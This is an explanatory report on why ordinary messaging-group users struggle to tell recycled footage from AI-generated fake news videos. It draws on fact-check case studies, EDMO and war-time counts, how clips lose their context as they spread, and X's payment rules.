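# Recycled and AI-Generated Fake Videos: Why Ordinary Users Struggle to Detect Them

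## What recycled and AI-generated fake videos are

False news videos come mostly in two forms. Recycled footage is a genuine recording presented as showing a different event, usually a current one. An AI-generated clip is a video produced wholly or largely without a camera by a generative model, a program trained on a great deal of existing video. People post both as news of wars, disasters and accidents, and others forward them to family and neighbourhood chats.

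A group member here is someone who receives clips through a messaging or community group and has no forensic training or paid tools. In August 2026, they might have received a video of a corridor whose ceiling seemed to be coming down, with a text about a 7.7 magnitude earthquake off eastern Indonesia. They would need to find out whether a camera recorded the video and whether it shows what the caption says. People in a chat tend to combine these questions into "is this real?", but each has its own answer.

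The corridor video is real footage with a false caption. *Old videos of 2025 Philippines earthquake shared* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traces it to an earthquake in the Philippines the previous October. The caption wrongly linked it to a real earthquake in Indonesia, which struck on 15 August and killed at least 70 people. In June, people had already falsely shared the same video as damage from another Philippine earthquake.

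This is why proof that a clip is "real" can mislead. Suppose the group member runs the corridor video through a detector, software that scores how likely a clip is to be AI-generated. A perfect detector would find that it isn't. If someone then pastes that result into the chat, the others will probably read it as confirmation that the video shows Indonesia today, which the detector never tested. A reverse image search helps with recycled footage. It searches the web with a picture, such as a still from the video, to find other copies and their dates.

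Unlike a recycled video, an AI-generated one was not recorded by a camera. On 2 April 2026, a 7.4 magnitude earthquake toppled buildings in northern Indonesia and killed one person. By that evening, Sharon (2026) had reported in *Destruction in Indonesia after earthquake?* that a viral video of the panic and destruction was AI-generated. A search for an earlier event behind such a clip may find nothing, because there may not have been one. An AI-generated clip is deceptive when someone presents it as a recording, but not when its caption says it is AI-made.

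The wider term "out-of-context" covers any unaltered image or video whose caption misstates its time, place or subject. Recycled footage is the most common case, but still photographs are also misused this way. *Out-of-context photos are a powerful low-tech form of misinformation* (Fazio, 2020) describes a picture of stripped supermarket shelves that the conservative group Turning Point USA posted to criticize socialism. The photographer had taken it in Japan after the 2011 earthquake.

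### Where the pictures come from

Old disaster footage is an obvious source for recycled videos, and one post can combine clips from several disasters. Full Fact's *Indonesian earthquake video compilation includes old clips from Philippines and Taiwan* describes a compilation in which a clip of a leaning brown building came from Taiwan in April 2024, and a clip of young people sheltering under black chairs came from the Philippines in October 2025. Each shot in such a compilation may need its own search, because finding the source of one does not date the others.

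Misleading war videos come from more varied sources. Anastasovska's *When war goes viral* describes cases from the North Macedonian fact-checking site Truthmeter. People presented a 2013 video from a hospital in Egypt as Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and footage of an October 2023 demonstration in Istanbul as a new reaction to the attack on Rafah. Both videos show roughly what their captions describe (a hospital, a protest), so nothing in the footage may look out of place.

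Some videos are real recordings of staged scenes, so what they appear to show never happened. One video in Anastasovska's collection shows black body bags lined up in front of a stage. The post described them as Polish soldiers brought home dead from Ukraine, but they were props at an anti-war protest in Warsaw. A Polish inscription behind them said that the worst day of peace beats the best day of war, which would have made the protest clear to anyone who could read it. In 2022, Jakarta put on a zombie-themed train ride to promote public transport. By March 2023, people were passing off video of it as footage of a virus in China, a claim that Cercone, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined.

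Video-game footage does not fit neatly into either of the two main forms, because no camera recorded it and no AI model generated it. Anastasovska traces an old game clip that was first shared as a Houthi attack on an American destroyer in January 2024 and later as a Houthi attack on the aircraft carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower. Conventional computer-generated imagery is also hard to classify. Truthmeter found one such clip circulating as a Russian missile strike on a weapons depot. A group member who knows that a video is not AI-generated therefore still cannot assume that it was filmed.

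Other fake videos show scenes invented by an AI generator. Some are entertainment that has been separated from its original context. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) is part of the American fact-checkers' series on "AI-slop", short vertical videos that people generate hoping they will go viral. The runaway robots belong to a trend about technology out of control. Others imitate news. *Video of Burj Khalifa collapsing, Iran missile attack AI-GENERATED*, by the Philippine fact-checking group VERA Files, examines a Facebook video that showed the tower's collapse, panic in Iran and a missile strike on military trucks.

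### What a video generator does

A video generator creates new footage rather than finding old clips or stitching them together. Developers train the model by adding noise to real videos until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to predict the noise at each stage. Making a clip reverses this process, according to *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026), written for the generator company Runway. The model starts from something like television static and removes a little noise at a time over dozens of steps, guided by the user's prompt. Rough shapes appear first and details later. Other parts of the model relate each frame to the frames around it, so that a car stays the same car as the camera moves. In text-to-video generation the user supplies only a written prompt, and the model fills in whatever the words leave open. In image-to-video generation the user adds a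 picture, typically as the first frame, and the model has to extend it in time while preserving its identity and visual details (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Video Generation Models*). If the picture is a photograph of an actual street, the shopfronts and the hills behind them carry over, and the model makes up only what happens next. A viewer who lives there will correctly recognise the street, and may take that as proof that an invented event, such as a building collapsing, really happened.

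Current generators accept much more than one picture. Seedance 2.5, a model from TikTok's parent company, makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound in a single pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Li and colleagues also describe video-to-video generation, in which a model changes an existing video according to an instruction while keeping its layout and movement. The result can combine motion recorded by a camera with visuals generated entirely by a model, which blurs the distinction between recorded and generated video.

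### When the forms mix: the treadmill clip

On 18 June 2024, a 22-year-old woman died in Pontianak, Indonesia, after stumbling backwards off a treadmill and out of a third-floor gym window. A week later, NDTV's *Woman Stumbles Off Treadmill, Falls Out Of Gym Window In Indonesia* (2024) reported that a video of the accident had surfaced online. The security-camera footage was blurry, and the view was partly blocked.

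In mid-November 2026 a much clearer video of the fall appeared. Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Video Based On 2024 Indonesian Incident* (2026) compares it with the original and finds that it is an AI-generated re-enactment with a made-up view of the accident. The maker could have fed stills from the security footage to a generator or just described the accident in a prompt.

One version, on TikTok, ran for 1 minute 17 seconds and showed the fall for five seconds. The rest was narration in a British accent over stock-style shots of reporters, courtrooms and police cars. The narrator never mentioned Indonesia, called the woman Sienna, which was not her name, and said that she had opened the window herself without permission and jumped when the treadmill malfunctioned and sped up. (In NDTV's account of the 2024 video, she lost her balance after stopping to wipe her face with a towel.) The post said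 that the gym had to pay £500,000. The actual settlement, which a Pontianak court announced in July 2025, was 225 million rupiah, or about £9,400, and the gym's owner later received a suspended one-year sentence.

Neither question has a clear answer here. No camera recorded the five seconds, but a woman did die in very much this way. The caption is wrong about the money, and the narration is wrong about the name and the cause. Someone who searches for "woman falls from gym window treadmill" will find genuine news reports that seem to confirm the video, but they only show that a similar event happened.

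The usual tools did not help much either. Lead Stories uploaded the clip to Hive Moderation, SynthID and Sightengine, three services that look for signs of AI generation, and none found any. A reverse image search turned up no copy from before mid-November 2026, which is equally consistent with a new fake and new footage. The fact-checkers settled the question by comparing the clip side by side with the 2024 recording, which they could do only because they knew that recording existed.

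A newspaper article may have made the recycled video harder to detect. On 15 November, four days before the fact check came out, the Indian daily Deccan Chronicle published *22-Year-Old Woman Dies After Falling From Gym Window in Indonesia* (2026). The article gave no date for the accident, credited its picture to X and said further details were awaited. The age, the country, the floor and the treadmill all match the 2024 death, so this was very probably the same accident, reported as if it had just happened. A careful group member who looked for a news source that week could have found this article.

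AI-generated clips also get recycled. In December 2025, an X account posted a video of a subway line collapsing in Taiwan, and it still needed debunking the following August (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Of Subway Line Collapse In Taiwan Was Made With AI*, 2026). Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows A Wedding Party Fall To The Street*, found that a clip of a balcony giving way under dancing wedding guests had been on Instagram since January, with a note from its creator saying it was made with AI, before it resurfaced on X in July. Finding an older copy can therefore expose an AI-generated clip too, sometimes because the older post still carries the label.

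### Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes

Who is to blame for a false video depends on what the person sharing it knew. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan drew the distinction most people now use in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. As the Council's *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment* summarises it, misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, while disinformation is false information that they share knowingly, to cause harm. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe reports that Wardle's 2019 version emphasises awareness, describing people who spread misinformation as not realising that it is false.

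Misinformation and disinformation describe acts of sharing, so the same clip can be both. Whoever captioned the Warsaw body bags "Polish soldiers" was spreading disinformation if they knew what the bags were. Someone who believes the caption and forwards the post out of alarm is spreading misinformation. The definitions fit less well when someone invents a balcony collapse to get views but doesn't wish anyone any particular harm. Wardle's third category, malinformation, covers genuine information that people share to cause harm. Recycled footage belongs with the other two because the claim attached to it is false, even though the recording is genuine.

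"Deepfake" is a more confusing term. It ordinarily means a video that manipulates a real person's likeness so that they seem to do or say something they did not. Retta uses it only in this sense and treats invented scenes with no real person in them as a different, and far more common, use of the same technology. VERA Files' *Video showing Marcos collapsing, being taken to hospital is FAKE* (2026) concerns a deepfake in the ordinary sense, a 22-second clip in which a man resembling the Philippine president collapses at a podium. Its creator had labelled the original as AI-generated. The subway, balcony and April earthquake videos show events and include nobody whom viewers are meant to recognise.

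A group member can more easily check a fake video of a president than one of unknown people. A president has a press office, a public schedule and reporters who follow him around, so evidence against a fake video of him collapsing soon appears. If a clip shows a balcony collapsing at a wedding party in an unnamed street, no guest will come forward to say that the balcony held. A lack of news coverage is also weak evidence against the clip when viewers can't tell which country it is supposed to show.

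European law uses the word "deepfake" more broadly. The EU's AI Act applies it to any AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, according to *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act* (2026) by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The European Commission kept that definition in its later guidelines, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A generated video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing would seem to qualify, since the tower exists. Purely invented scenes are less certain. SRD Rechtsanwälte considered a realistic AI image of crowds in a made-up town celebrating a German World Cup win, and concluded that on a narrow reading it would probably not be a deepfake, because neither the people nor the place is real.

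## How common each form is in fact-checked claims

Most of the evidence on how common each form is comes from counting fact-checks. Organisations such as Full Fact and Lead Stories publish articles about false claims they investigate, and researchers sort those articles by what was wrong with the pictures. In the counts that separate the two forms, recycled footage is much more common than AI-generated clips, even in a recent war. But fact-checkers choose which claims to write about, so the mix in a group chat may be very different.

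### The record up to 2023

Google researchers and several fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact, built the largest of these counts, a dataset called AMMeBa (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). Human raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact-checks, the last of them from November 2023. For each claim, they judged whether it would make no sense, lose much of its force or lack evidence without an image, video or audio recording. About 80% of the most recent claims passed this test. Videos overtook images in 2022 and eventually appeared in more than 60% of the claims that involved media, so about half of all the recent claims came with a video.

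For images, the raters also recorded how the picture misled. Most often it was shown out of context, and such cases were still the majority when the collection ended. Dufour and colleagues did not sort videos in the same detail, so their dataset is only indirect evidence about recycled footage. But reposting an old video takes no more skill than reposting an old photograph, so the pattern for videos is probably similar.

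People had worried about AI-generated content since the late 2010s, but it was rare in these fact-checks until spring 2023, when it rose sharply. The raters stopped about half a year later, so their data cover only the start of the rise and end long before generators could make a half-minute clip with sound in one pass.

The dataset also leans towards American claims. Two American sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied about 30,000 of the fact-checks, more than a fifth. It includes only sites that use ClaimReview, a standard tag that lets search engines recognise a fact-check. In a 2023 survey of fact-checkers, 60% used the tag.

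### The European figures since late 2025

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checkers across Europe, publishes a more current series. Every month it sends these fact-checkers a questionnaire about the false claims they detected, it said in an interview with the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). It then adds up how many fact-checks they published and how many of those concerned content created or altered with AI.

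EDMO (2025) reported a record share of AI content for November 2025, and EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) reported another record for December. The share reached 20% in January 2026. It fell about three points in February and returned to 20% in March, the first full month of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). It fell six points in April, which EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) attributes to a lack of big events and perhaps to the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video-generating app. The share fell again in May, to about 11%, and recovered in June, when EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) points to a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance*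 (2026) shows another drop in August and a recovery in September.

| Month | Fact-checks on AI content | All fact-checks | Share | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 205 | 1,486 | 13.8% | EDMO, brief 54 |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 15.7% | EDMO, brief 55 |
| March 2026 | 338 | 1,690 | 20.0% | EDMO, brief 58 |
| April 2026 | 236 | 1,644 | 14.4% | EDMO, brief 59 |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15.4% | EDMO, report 1 |
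| September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 15.4% | EDMO, report 4 |

The shares for December, June and September are practically the same, differing by a third of a percentage point, or about five articles. The run of records in the winter therefore did not lead to a steady rise, although the generators kept improving.

EDMO's explanations for the changes in the AI share are only partly convincing. If AI content falls in quiet months, it should rise during a crisis, but the AI share fell in August, when a migration crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, pushed immigration to about 22% of all fact-checks. The Sora explanation has a similar problem, because the share was back at 15% two months after the April dip, even though the app had closed.

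A small rise in share can also accompany a large rise in the number of articles. Fact-checkers in the network published 1,253 articles in February, according to EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026), and about a third more in March. The AI share rose by only three points, but the number of articles about AI content rose by more than half, from roughly 210 to 338.

EDMO's "AI content" category includes still images as well as videos. In September it covered fake videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of an Indonesian volcano erupting, but also a picture of the Italian prime minister wearing a Palestinian flag. EDMO does not count videos separately, so the share for AI-generated videos alone must be lower than 15%.

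The remaining 85% is not all recycled footage. Much of it involves no images or video. One example is the false story that Angela Merkel had admitted to letting in migrants to curb the far right. EDMO publishes no matching figure for out-of-context images and videos, so its data can show whether AI content is becoming more common but not whether it has overtaken old footage.

The fact-checkers behind the figures also vary from month to month. Thirty-eight organisations answered the questionnaire for December, 32 for June and 35 for September. The German news agency dpa contributed in April and September but not in June. If a large newsroom that writes a lot about AI clips misses a month, the share can move by a point or so without any change in what people are posting.

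National figures are even less reliable. Three Italian fact-checking projects published 133 articles between them in October 2026, the month when EDMO's report focused on false claims about protests in France (EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026)). The Italian observatory noted that the share about immigration had fallen by five points (IDMO's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026)), which is about seven articles on a total that small.

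### Counting fakes in the wars with Iran

The best side-by-side count of the two forms covers fact-checks from the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Yasur, Ram and Ring (2025) made it in *Ballistic Fakes*, a study for the Israeli Internet Association. They searched Google's database of fact-checks for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages and added X posts by two Israeli groups, FakeReporter and Bodkim, which the database does not cover. After removing reposts and anything unrelated to the war, and splitting articles that dealt with several clips, they had 534 fact-checks from around the world and 58 from Israel.

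An outside coder then sorted each fact-check by the kind of deception it described, and the researchers reviewed a sample. The "out of context" category also included genuine content with the right time and place but a misleading framing. AI-generated content and content altered by other means had separate categories. A fact-check could fall into more than one category.

More than 70% of the false content was real material out of context, and about a fifth was AI-generated. The Jerusalem Post reports that the time was wrong in 76% of cases, the framing in 71% and the place in 63%. These categories overlap because a clip can be wrong on all three counts, as when people shared a 2015 video of a firefighting drill in China as an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa. The AI-generated items included a video of an Israeli soldier begging Iran for mercy.

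Video made up 84% of the false content, so this study is much closer to the group member's problem than AMMeBa or the EDMO series. Recycled and otherwise out-of-context material outnumbered AI-generated material by more than three to one.

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM had similar results that month. Of its 32 fact-checks on the conflict, 75% concerned recycled or misattributed videos. It also published 15 articles on AI fakes of all kinds. Nearly half of these, about seven, were about the war, which is just over a fifth of the 32. Indian organisations are prominent in the Israeli study, so some articles may be in both counts, and BOOM's numbers are only partly independent support.

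#### Did AI change wartime misinformation?

Some people who followed the same war closely had a different impression. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes slick, invented scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv and downed F-35 jets that spread in Persian, Urdu, Arabic and Western languages soon after Iran struck back. In its monthly brief for June, EDMO (2025) wrote that false stories about wars used to rely mostly on out-of-context pictures and that "AI is taking over", though it added that old footage was still circulating.

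Much of the disagreement is about what to compare AI with. Ring's announcement of *Ballistic Fakes* calls AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating false content in that war, ahead of traditional techniques such as editing. That is true of fabricated or altered content, but most of the misleading content showed real explosions and protests from elsewhere with changed captions. Yasur and colleagues considered a fifth a high share compared with other kinds of manipulation, but modest given how much the media talk about AI.

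View counts are a stronger argument that AI has changed things. Yasur and colleagues cite a BBC report from the middle of the war that dozens of AI-generated videos had drawn more than 100 million views. A tally of fact-checks counts each clip once, whether it had ten thousand views or ten million, so we can't use it to compare how many views AI-generated and recycled footage drew. Recycled footage may well have drawn as many or more.

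#### The 2026 war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 followed eight months of improvements in AI generators. It led to a lot of reporting about AI fakes, but no count as careful as the one for 2025. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, by Stuart Thompson of The New York Times (2026), described more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks. Without a matching count of recycled clips, that figure can't show which form was more common. Full Fact's *Israel-Iran misinformation is circulating online* (2025) gave a running total of "well over a dozen" videos and images, but it didn't separate AI-generated ones from miscaptioned ones.

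Old footage was still circulating during the 2026 war. In the war's first days, AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reported that pro-Iranian accounts were posting old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iranian missiles, alongside video-game footage and AI-generated combat scenes. One claim was that missiles had struck the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, but the video and picture offered as proof were online before the war started, according to NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (2026). Professionals were also fooled by such material. IWPR, a non-profit that supports journalists in conflict zones, reported that major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos and AI-generated content during both wars.

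Of the 1,690 fact-checks in EDMO's March figures, 665 were about the war and 338 were about AI content. EDMO does not give the overlap, but even if all 338 had been about the war, they would make up only about half of the war fact-checks. The true share must be lower, because some of the AI content concerned other subjects, such as deepfakes of the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar before the April election.

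If AI featured in the other 1,025 fact-checks as often as in all April fact-checks, about 14%, they would account for about 147 of the 338. That would leave about 190 for the war, or 29% of the war fact-checks. Using February's share of about 17% instead gives 25%. Both are above the fifth that Yasur and colleagues found in 2025, so AI fakes may have made up a larger share of fact-checks in the later war. But the gap is small, and EDMO's fact-checkers are European, while the 2025 study drew on organisations worldwide, especially in India and Jordan. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the rest was old footage. EDMO's *AI and more shaping Gulf War perceptions in Europe* (2026) called the AI videos an "unprecedented flood", which may be right about the volume even if most false claims about the war did not involve AI.

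Some cases fit neither form. One of the most widely shared false stories in March was that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that the videos of him were AI-generated. The videos were real, so anyone counting fact-checks by form has to decide how to classify one that is about AI but involves no AI-generated clip.

### From fact-checks to group chats

All these counts include only clips that fact-checkers chose to check. Yasur and colleagues found that most organisations concentrated on viral content, which leaves out clips that circulate only in a few dozen neighbourhood groups. A few busy newsrooms can also have a large effect on the totals. The Jordanian organisation Misbar wrote a quarter of the international fact-checks (134 of 534).

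The two Israeli groups also published nothing in Arabic, although Arabic speakers are about a fifth of the country's population. Fakes that circulated only in Arabic speakers' chats therefore had little chance of entering the Israeli part of the sample.

How easily a video can be proved false may also skew the numbers. Fact-checkers can often find the original of a recycled video and show its date. An AI-generated clip can be much harder to prove false, as with the treadmill re-enactment. If fact-checkers drop clips they can't prove false, AI-generated ones are probably missing more often. On the other hand, AI is a fashionable subject, and a newsroom might choose an AI fake over another recycled video, so the overall direction of the skew is hard to guess.

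The number of articles is also a poor guide to how many copies of a video circulate. One article can cover a clip that thousands of people have forwarded, and a famous fake can be counted ten times because ten organisations each wrote about it.

Sampling messages from the groups themselves would avoid most of these problems. In a study described by Dufour and colleagues, Reis and co-workers partly did this by looking for images from fact-checked claims in public WhatsApp groups before Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. This showed which known fakes had reached the groups, but it could not find fakes that nobody had checked. The researchers also did not label how each image misled. They studied only images, years before AI-generated clips became common, and only public groups. Family chats, where people mostly know one another, could be quite different.

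The number a group member most needs is the base rate, the share of AI-generated clips among all the clips they receive, including true ones. Even a perfect count of false clips would not provide it. Suppose two chats each receive 1,000 videos a year, and a fifth of the false ones are AI-generated, as in the June 2025 study. In a quiet family chat, 20 of the videos might be false, so four would be AI-generated, or 0.4% of the total. In a group devoted to war news, 200 might be false, so 40 would be AI-generated, or 4%. A random clip in the war group is therefore ten times as likely to be AI-generated, even though the mix of fakes is the same in both chats.

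## How a clip reaches a group chat as current news

A group member usually sees only the last copy of a clip. Someone found or generated the video, someone captioned it, and other accounts copied it between platforms before a friend shared it in the chat. Each step can remove details such as who first posted the video, when, and what they wrote under it. Information in the picture itself, such as a stamped username, usually stays with the video, but the description, date, comments and any warning label belong to the post and are not saved with the file.

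### Before there is any footage

People want to see an event as soon as they hear about it, but verified footage takes time. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, describes this delay in Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* (2026) as a vacuum that misinformation fills immediately. This year's war with Iran began on a Saturday, and by the following Wednesday, fabricated visuals exaggerating Iran's military success had drawn more than 21.9 million views on X alone, according to a NewsGuard count that AFP reported.

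At this stage a group member has no genuine footage to compare a clip with. Even people with far better sources can be unsure. Ward reports that the fake videos of the Abraham Lincoln on fire were so convincing that President Trump said he had called his generals to check.

Within hours of the Liverpool footballer Diogo Jota's death in a car crash in Spain in July 2025, people were sharing "leaked footage" of the wreck. Full Fact's *Clip shared with claims it shows Diogo Jota's crash predates accident* traces the clip to a Facebook post of 14 May with a different caption. The car in it was black, while Jota's was green. Calling the footage "leaked" gave viewers a reason not to expect it on the news. Full Fact could not confirm who filmed it or where, so even professional fact-checkers can fail to find a clip's origin once enough people have copied it.

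### Finding or making a clip

People share old videos as current news even when there is plenty of real footage. In June 2026, Albanians were protesting against a luxury resort that Ivanka Trump and her husband, Jared Kushner, were backing on a protected stretch of coast. Social media was already full of genuine videos of the protests, but people also posted old videos of football crowds as if they showed the protesters.

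Vladisavljević (2026), in *The Videos Do Not Show Protests in Albania but Football Fan Gatherings*, traced a Facebook Reel of 8 June captioned "Albania, protest against Trump's investment". The Reel joined two clips. In one, fans of Deportivo de La Coruña walk beside a beach in A Coruña, in north-western Spain, celebrating their return to the top division. A Facebook page for the club's followers had posted the original on 31 May. The other shows supporters of Wisła Kraków celebrating their own promotion a week earlier in the main square of Kraków, Poland. The footage was therefore only one or two weeks old, recent enough for the clothes and the weather to look right.

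Football celebrations are easy to pass off as protests because they fill streets with chanting people who often carry nothing readable to show why they are there. On 11 June, an X account posted a chanting, drumming crowd as that day's anti-immigrant protest in Belfast. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Chanting, Clapping, And Drumming Protesters In Belfast*, found that the clip was already online in May with a caption about football fans in Germany. In July 2021, people shared footage of Argentina's Copa América celebrations in Buenos Aires as a protest in Cuba, according to PolitiFact.

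Other clips about the Albanian resort came much closer to the truth. *Amid widespread protests, Albanian island project also sparks flood of fake claims* (Nilsson-Julien and Schumann, 2026) examines a video that people presented as the prime minister's house on fire. Protesters in Albania had burned a villa in February, but it was the former home of the communist leader Enver Hoxha. A group member who recognised the country, the language and even the city could still believe the false claim.

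Someone with an AI generator does not need to find a suitable clip and may not have any event in mind. The clip of a large ship vanishing under a giant wave seems to have started this way. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) found a copy posted on 14 March 2026 by an Instagram account about AI and innovation. The post had an AI label, and its caption also stated that the footage was AI-generated. The caption described the clip as already viral, with about 8.9 million views in a day, so this was probably not the first copy. Lead Stories could not identify the creator.

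### What the caption changes

A false description often stays with a clip more easily than the true one. The Deportivo page identified its video in the post, so only people who opened that post could read the description. Full Fact's *Footage of Spanish football fans shared as Albanian protest* (2026) examined a version with text over the picture placing the scene in Albania. Anyone who saved this copy also saved the false location, but not the real one.

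A reposted video sometimes shows its source by accident. Before Algeria played Argentina at the 2026 World Cup, a TikTok user posted a video of a stadium crowd and claimed it showed Algerian fans chanting that Lionel Messi was the enemy of God. Lead Stories' *Video Does Not Show Algerian Fans Chanting* (2026) found the same video from 11 June with different captions and music. The earlier account's TikTok name was still visible in the repost, so anyone who noticed it could use it to find the older version.

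The chant came from a different video. Nobody in the stadium appeared to be chanting, and Lead Stories matched the sound to another clip, down to its starting beat. TikTok users had put the same audio on 531 videos. Viewers who understand the words on a soundtrack therefore can't rely on them to learn about the people on screen, even if both the footage and the sound are genuine.

A poster can also imitate a news organisation. Munmun, of the Bangladeshi fact-checking site Dismislab, tracked a video from France that people shared as showing Moroccans causing havoc after entering Spain. One copy appeared on a Facebook profile using the name and identity of a Bangladeshi television station's Europe correspondent. Others appeared on pages that described themselves as online news portals, and on an account run from India. Each new audience was less likely to know the language in which the original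 event was reported, and so less likely to come across a report about it.

Losing its caption was enough for the ship video to pass as real. On 5 October, an X user posted it, saying they still couldn't work out how people had crossed this ocean with medieval technology. The post had no AI label and didn't mention a date, a place or a shipwreck, so there was little in it to disprove. But the remark only makes sense if the sea is real, so a viewer with no other information would naturally assume it was.

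### Copies of copies

Once a caption attracts attention, other accounts repost the clip with it. The Spanish footage spread on X, Facebook and Instagram and drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to MEAWW's *Does the video show an Albanian protest against Jared Kushner-linked project?*. Full Fact published its correction on 9 June, a day after the Reel appeared, but people were still sharing the clips on 24 June, when Vladisavljević's article came out. EDMO included out-of-context footage of the protests on its June map of particularly widespread false claims in Europe.

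Footage of the same Kraków celebration returned in July with a caption claiming that it showed Spain turned into a "sea of red" after winning the World Cup. DigitEYE India's *Does this video show Spain fans celebrating the 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026) traced it back to Poland. A YouTube uploader correctly identified the Wisła fans but wrote that they were celebrating after a match against Cracovia on 23 May, whereas Vladisavljević links the celebration to a win over Pogoń Siedlce on 24 May. Someone who finds an older copy may therefore learn that a caption is false but still get the wrong match and date.

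Copying a video also removes the comments and corrections attached to it. When the video of the Buenos Aires crowd circulated as footage from Cuba, many people pointed out the mistake under the post. Munmun found commenters who were rightly suspicious of the French video, although they mistook it for AI-generated footage. On X, users can attach a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post if enough contributors with differing views rate it helpful. If someone downloads a video with such a note and uploads it to Facebook or Telegram, the new copy doesn't include the note.

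Image quality also falls, because platforms re-encode uploads. Vladisavljević noted that the original A Coruña video had a higher resolution, which made it clearer that the people were football supporters. In the copies, their blue-and-white shirts are harder to tell from ordinary clothes. Re-encoding can also change an AI detector's result for a clip. Some people lower the quality on purpose. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) describes video game recordings that people ran through filters to make them look low-resolution. According to the article, the same three clips from the military game Arma 3 had turned up at the start of every new conflict for a decade.

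A clip can be too poor in quality for anyone to identify. ASL19's *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War*, a review of false claims on Persian-language social media, includes a video of motorcyclists fleeing while a police car turns and joins them. People shared it as footage of Tehran on 11 March, supposedly filmed after security forces spotted an Israeli drone. A copy from 24 January, with a different explanation, showed that the video was older. But the picture was too poor to verify the other details, so ASL19 could not establish what the video showed.

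The file may once have held metadata showing when the video was recorded or that an AI tool generated it. Platforms and messaging apps commonly remove this data, and a screen recording creates a new file with a new date. A group member who checks the file's properties will therefore usually see when someone saved it, rather than when the video was made.

### Why people post them

Governments and their supporters use both recycled and AI-generated videos. ASL19 found that official Iranian embassy accounts had shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, which seems to have come from an unrelated account. The embassies' posts gave the clip an official source, so a reader who saw only those copies could reasonably think that Iran's government had supplied the footage. Opponents of the Iranian government also spread fakes, including an AI-generated video of a drone strike on its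 security forces.

Some people pass off old or fake clips as current news for money. X pays some users according to how many paying subscribers see their posts, so a dramatic clip can earn money even if the poster has no interest in the war. In NDTV's *Pakistan Man Hacked 31 Accounts To Spread AI Videos*, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, says 99% of such cases are people just trying to game the payments. X can see the payment records, but Bier gave the figure in passing, so it is probably an impression rather than a measurement.

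#### X's rule on AI war videos

On 3 March 2026, three days after the war began, Bier announced a penalty for posting AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them. According to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* page, X suspends users who do this from the payment programme for 90 days and permanently ends their payments after a further violation.

Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that X's labelling rule applies only to members of the payment programme and only to videos of armed conflict. Videos that break the rule can stay up, 404 Media notes, because X suspends the payments and not the account. The rule doesn't cover real footage from an earlier war or the football crowds, because neither was made with AI. It doesn't cover the ship either, because that video has nothing to do with a war.

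Bier said X would find violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools. Both methods have large gaps. About a week after the announcement, Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*, an AFP report, cited a study finding that more than 90% of Community Notes are never published. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, told AFP that people can remove the metadata. He still thought the rule was reasonable in principle because it reduces the reward for posting fakes.

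There is little public evidence that X enforced the rule. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their payments. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors online extremism and disinformation, said the feeds he watched were still full of AI-generated war content. One paying account ignored Bier's request to label a video of the Burj Khalifa in flames, and the video passed two million views. These observations come from the rule's first days, and X may have become stricter later.

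In July, Bier said that X had identified 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest payment cycle and would redirect more than $1 million to the original creators, according to Sizov's *X Cracks Down on Creators Who Steal Content* (2026), a Ukrainian report. If the two figures cover the same posts, each earned about 70 cents on average, so a person would have to copy many posts to earn much. The person X treats as a clip's original creator may only have been the first to bring it over from another platform.

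In August, X announced that it was ending revenue sharing. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the incentives had become misaligned, with some users recycling other people's content for payouts, according to *Elon Musk's X ends creator payouts* (Pavithran, 2026). Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026), which replaced revenue sharing in September, downloaded and re-uploaded videos earn nothing, even with a filter or text overlay. Posts also earn nothing if X considers them misleading or if they have a helpful Community Note. X kept the same penalty for undisclosed AI war videos.

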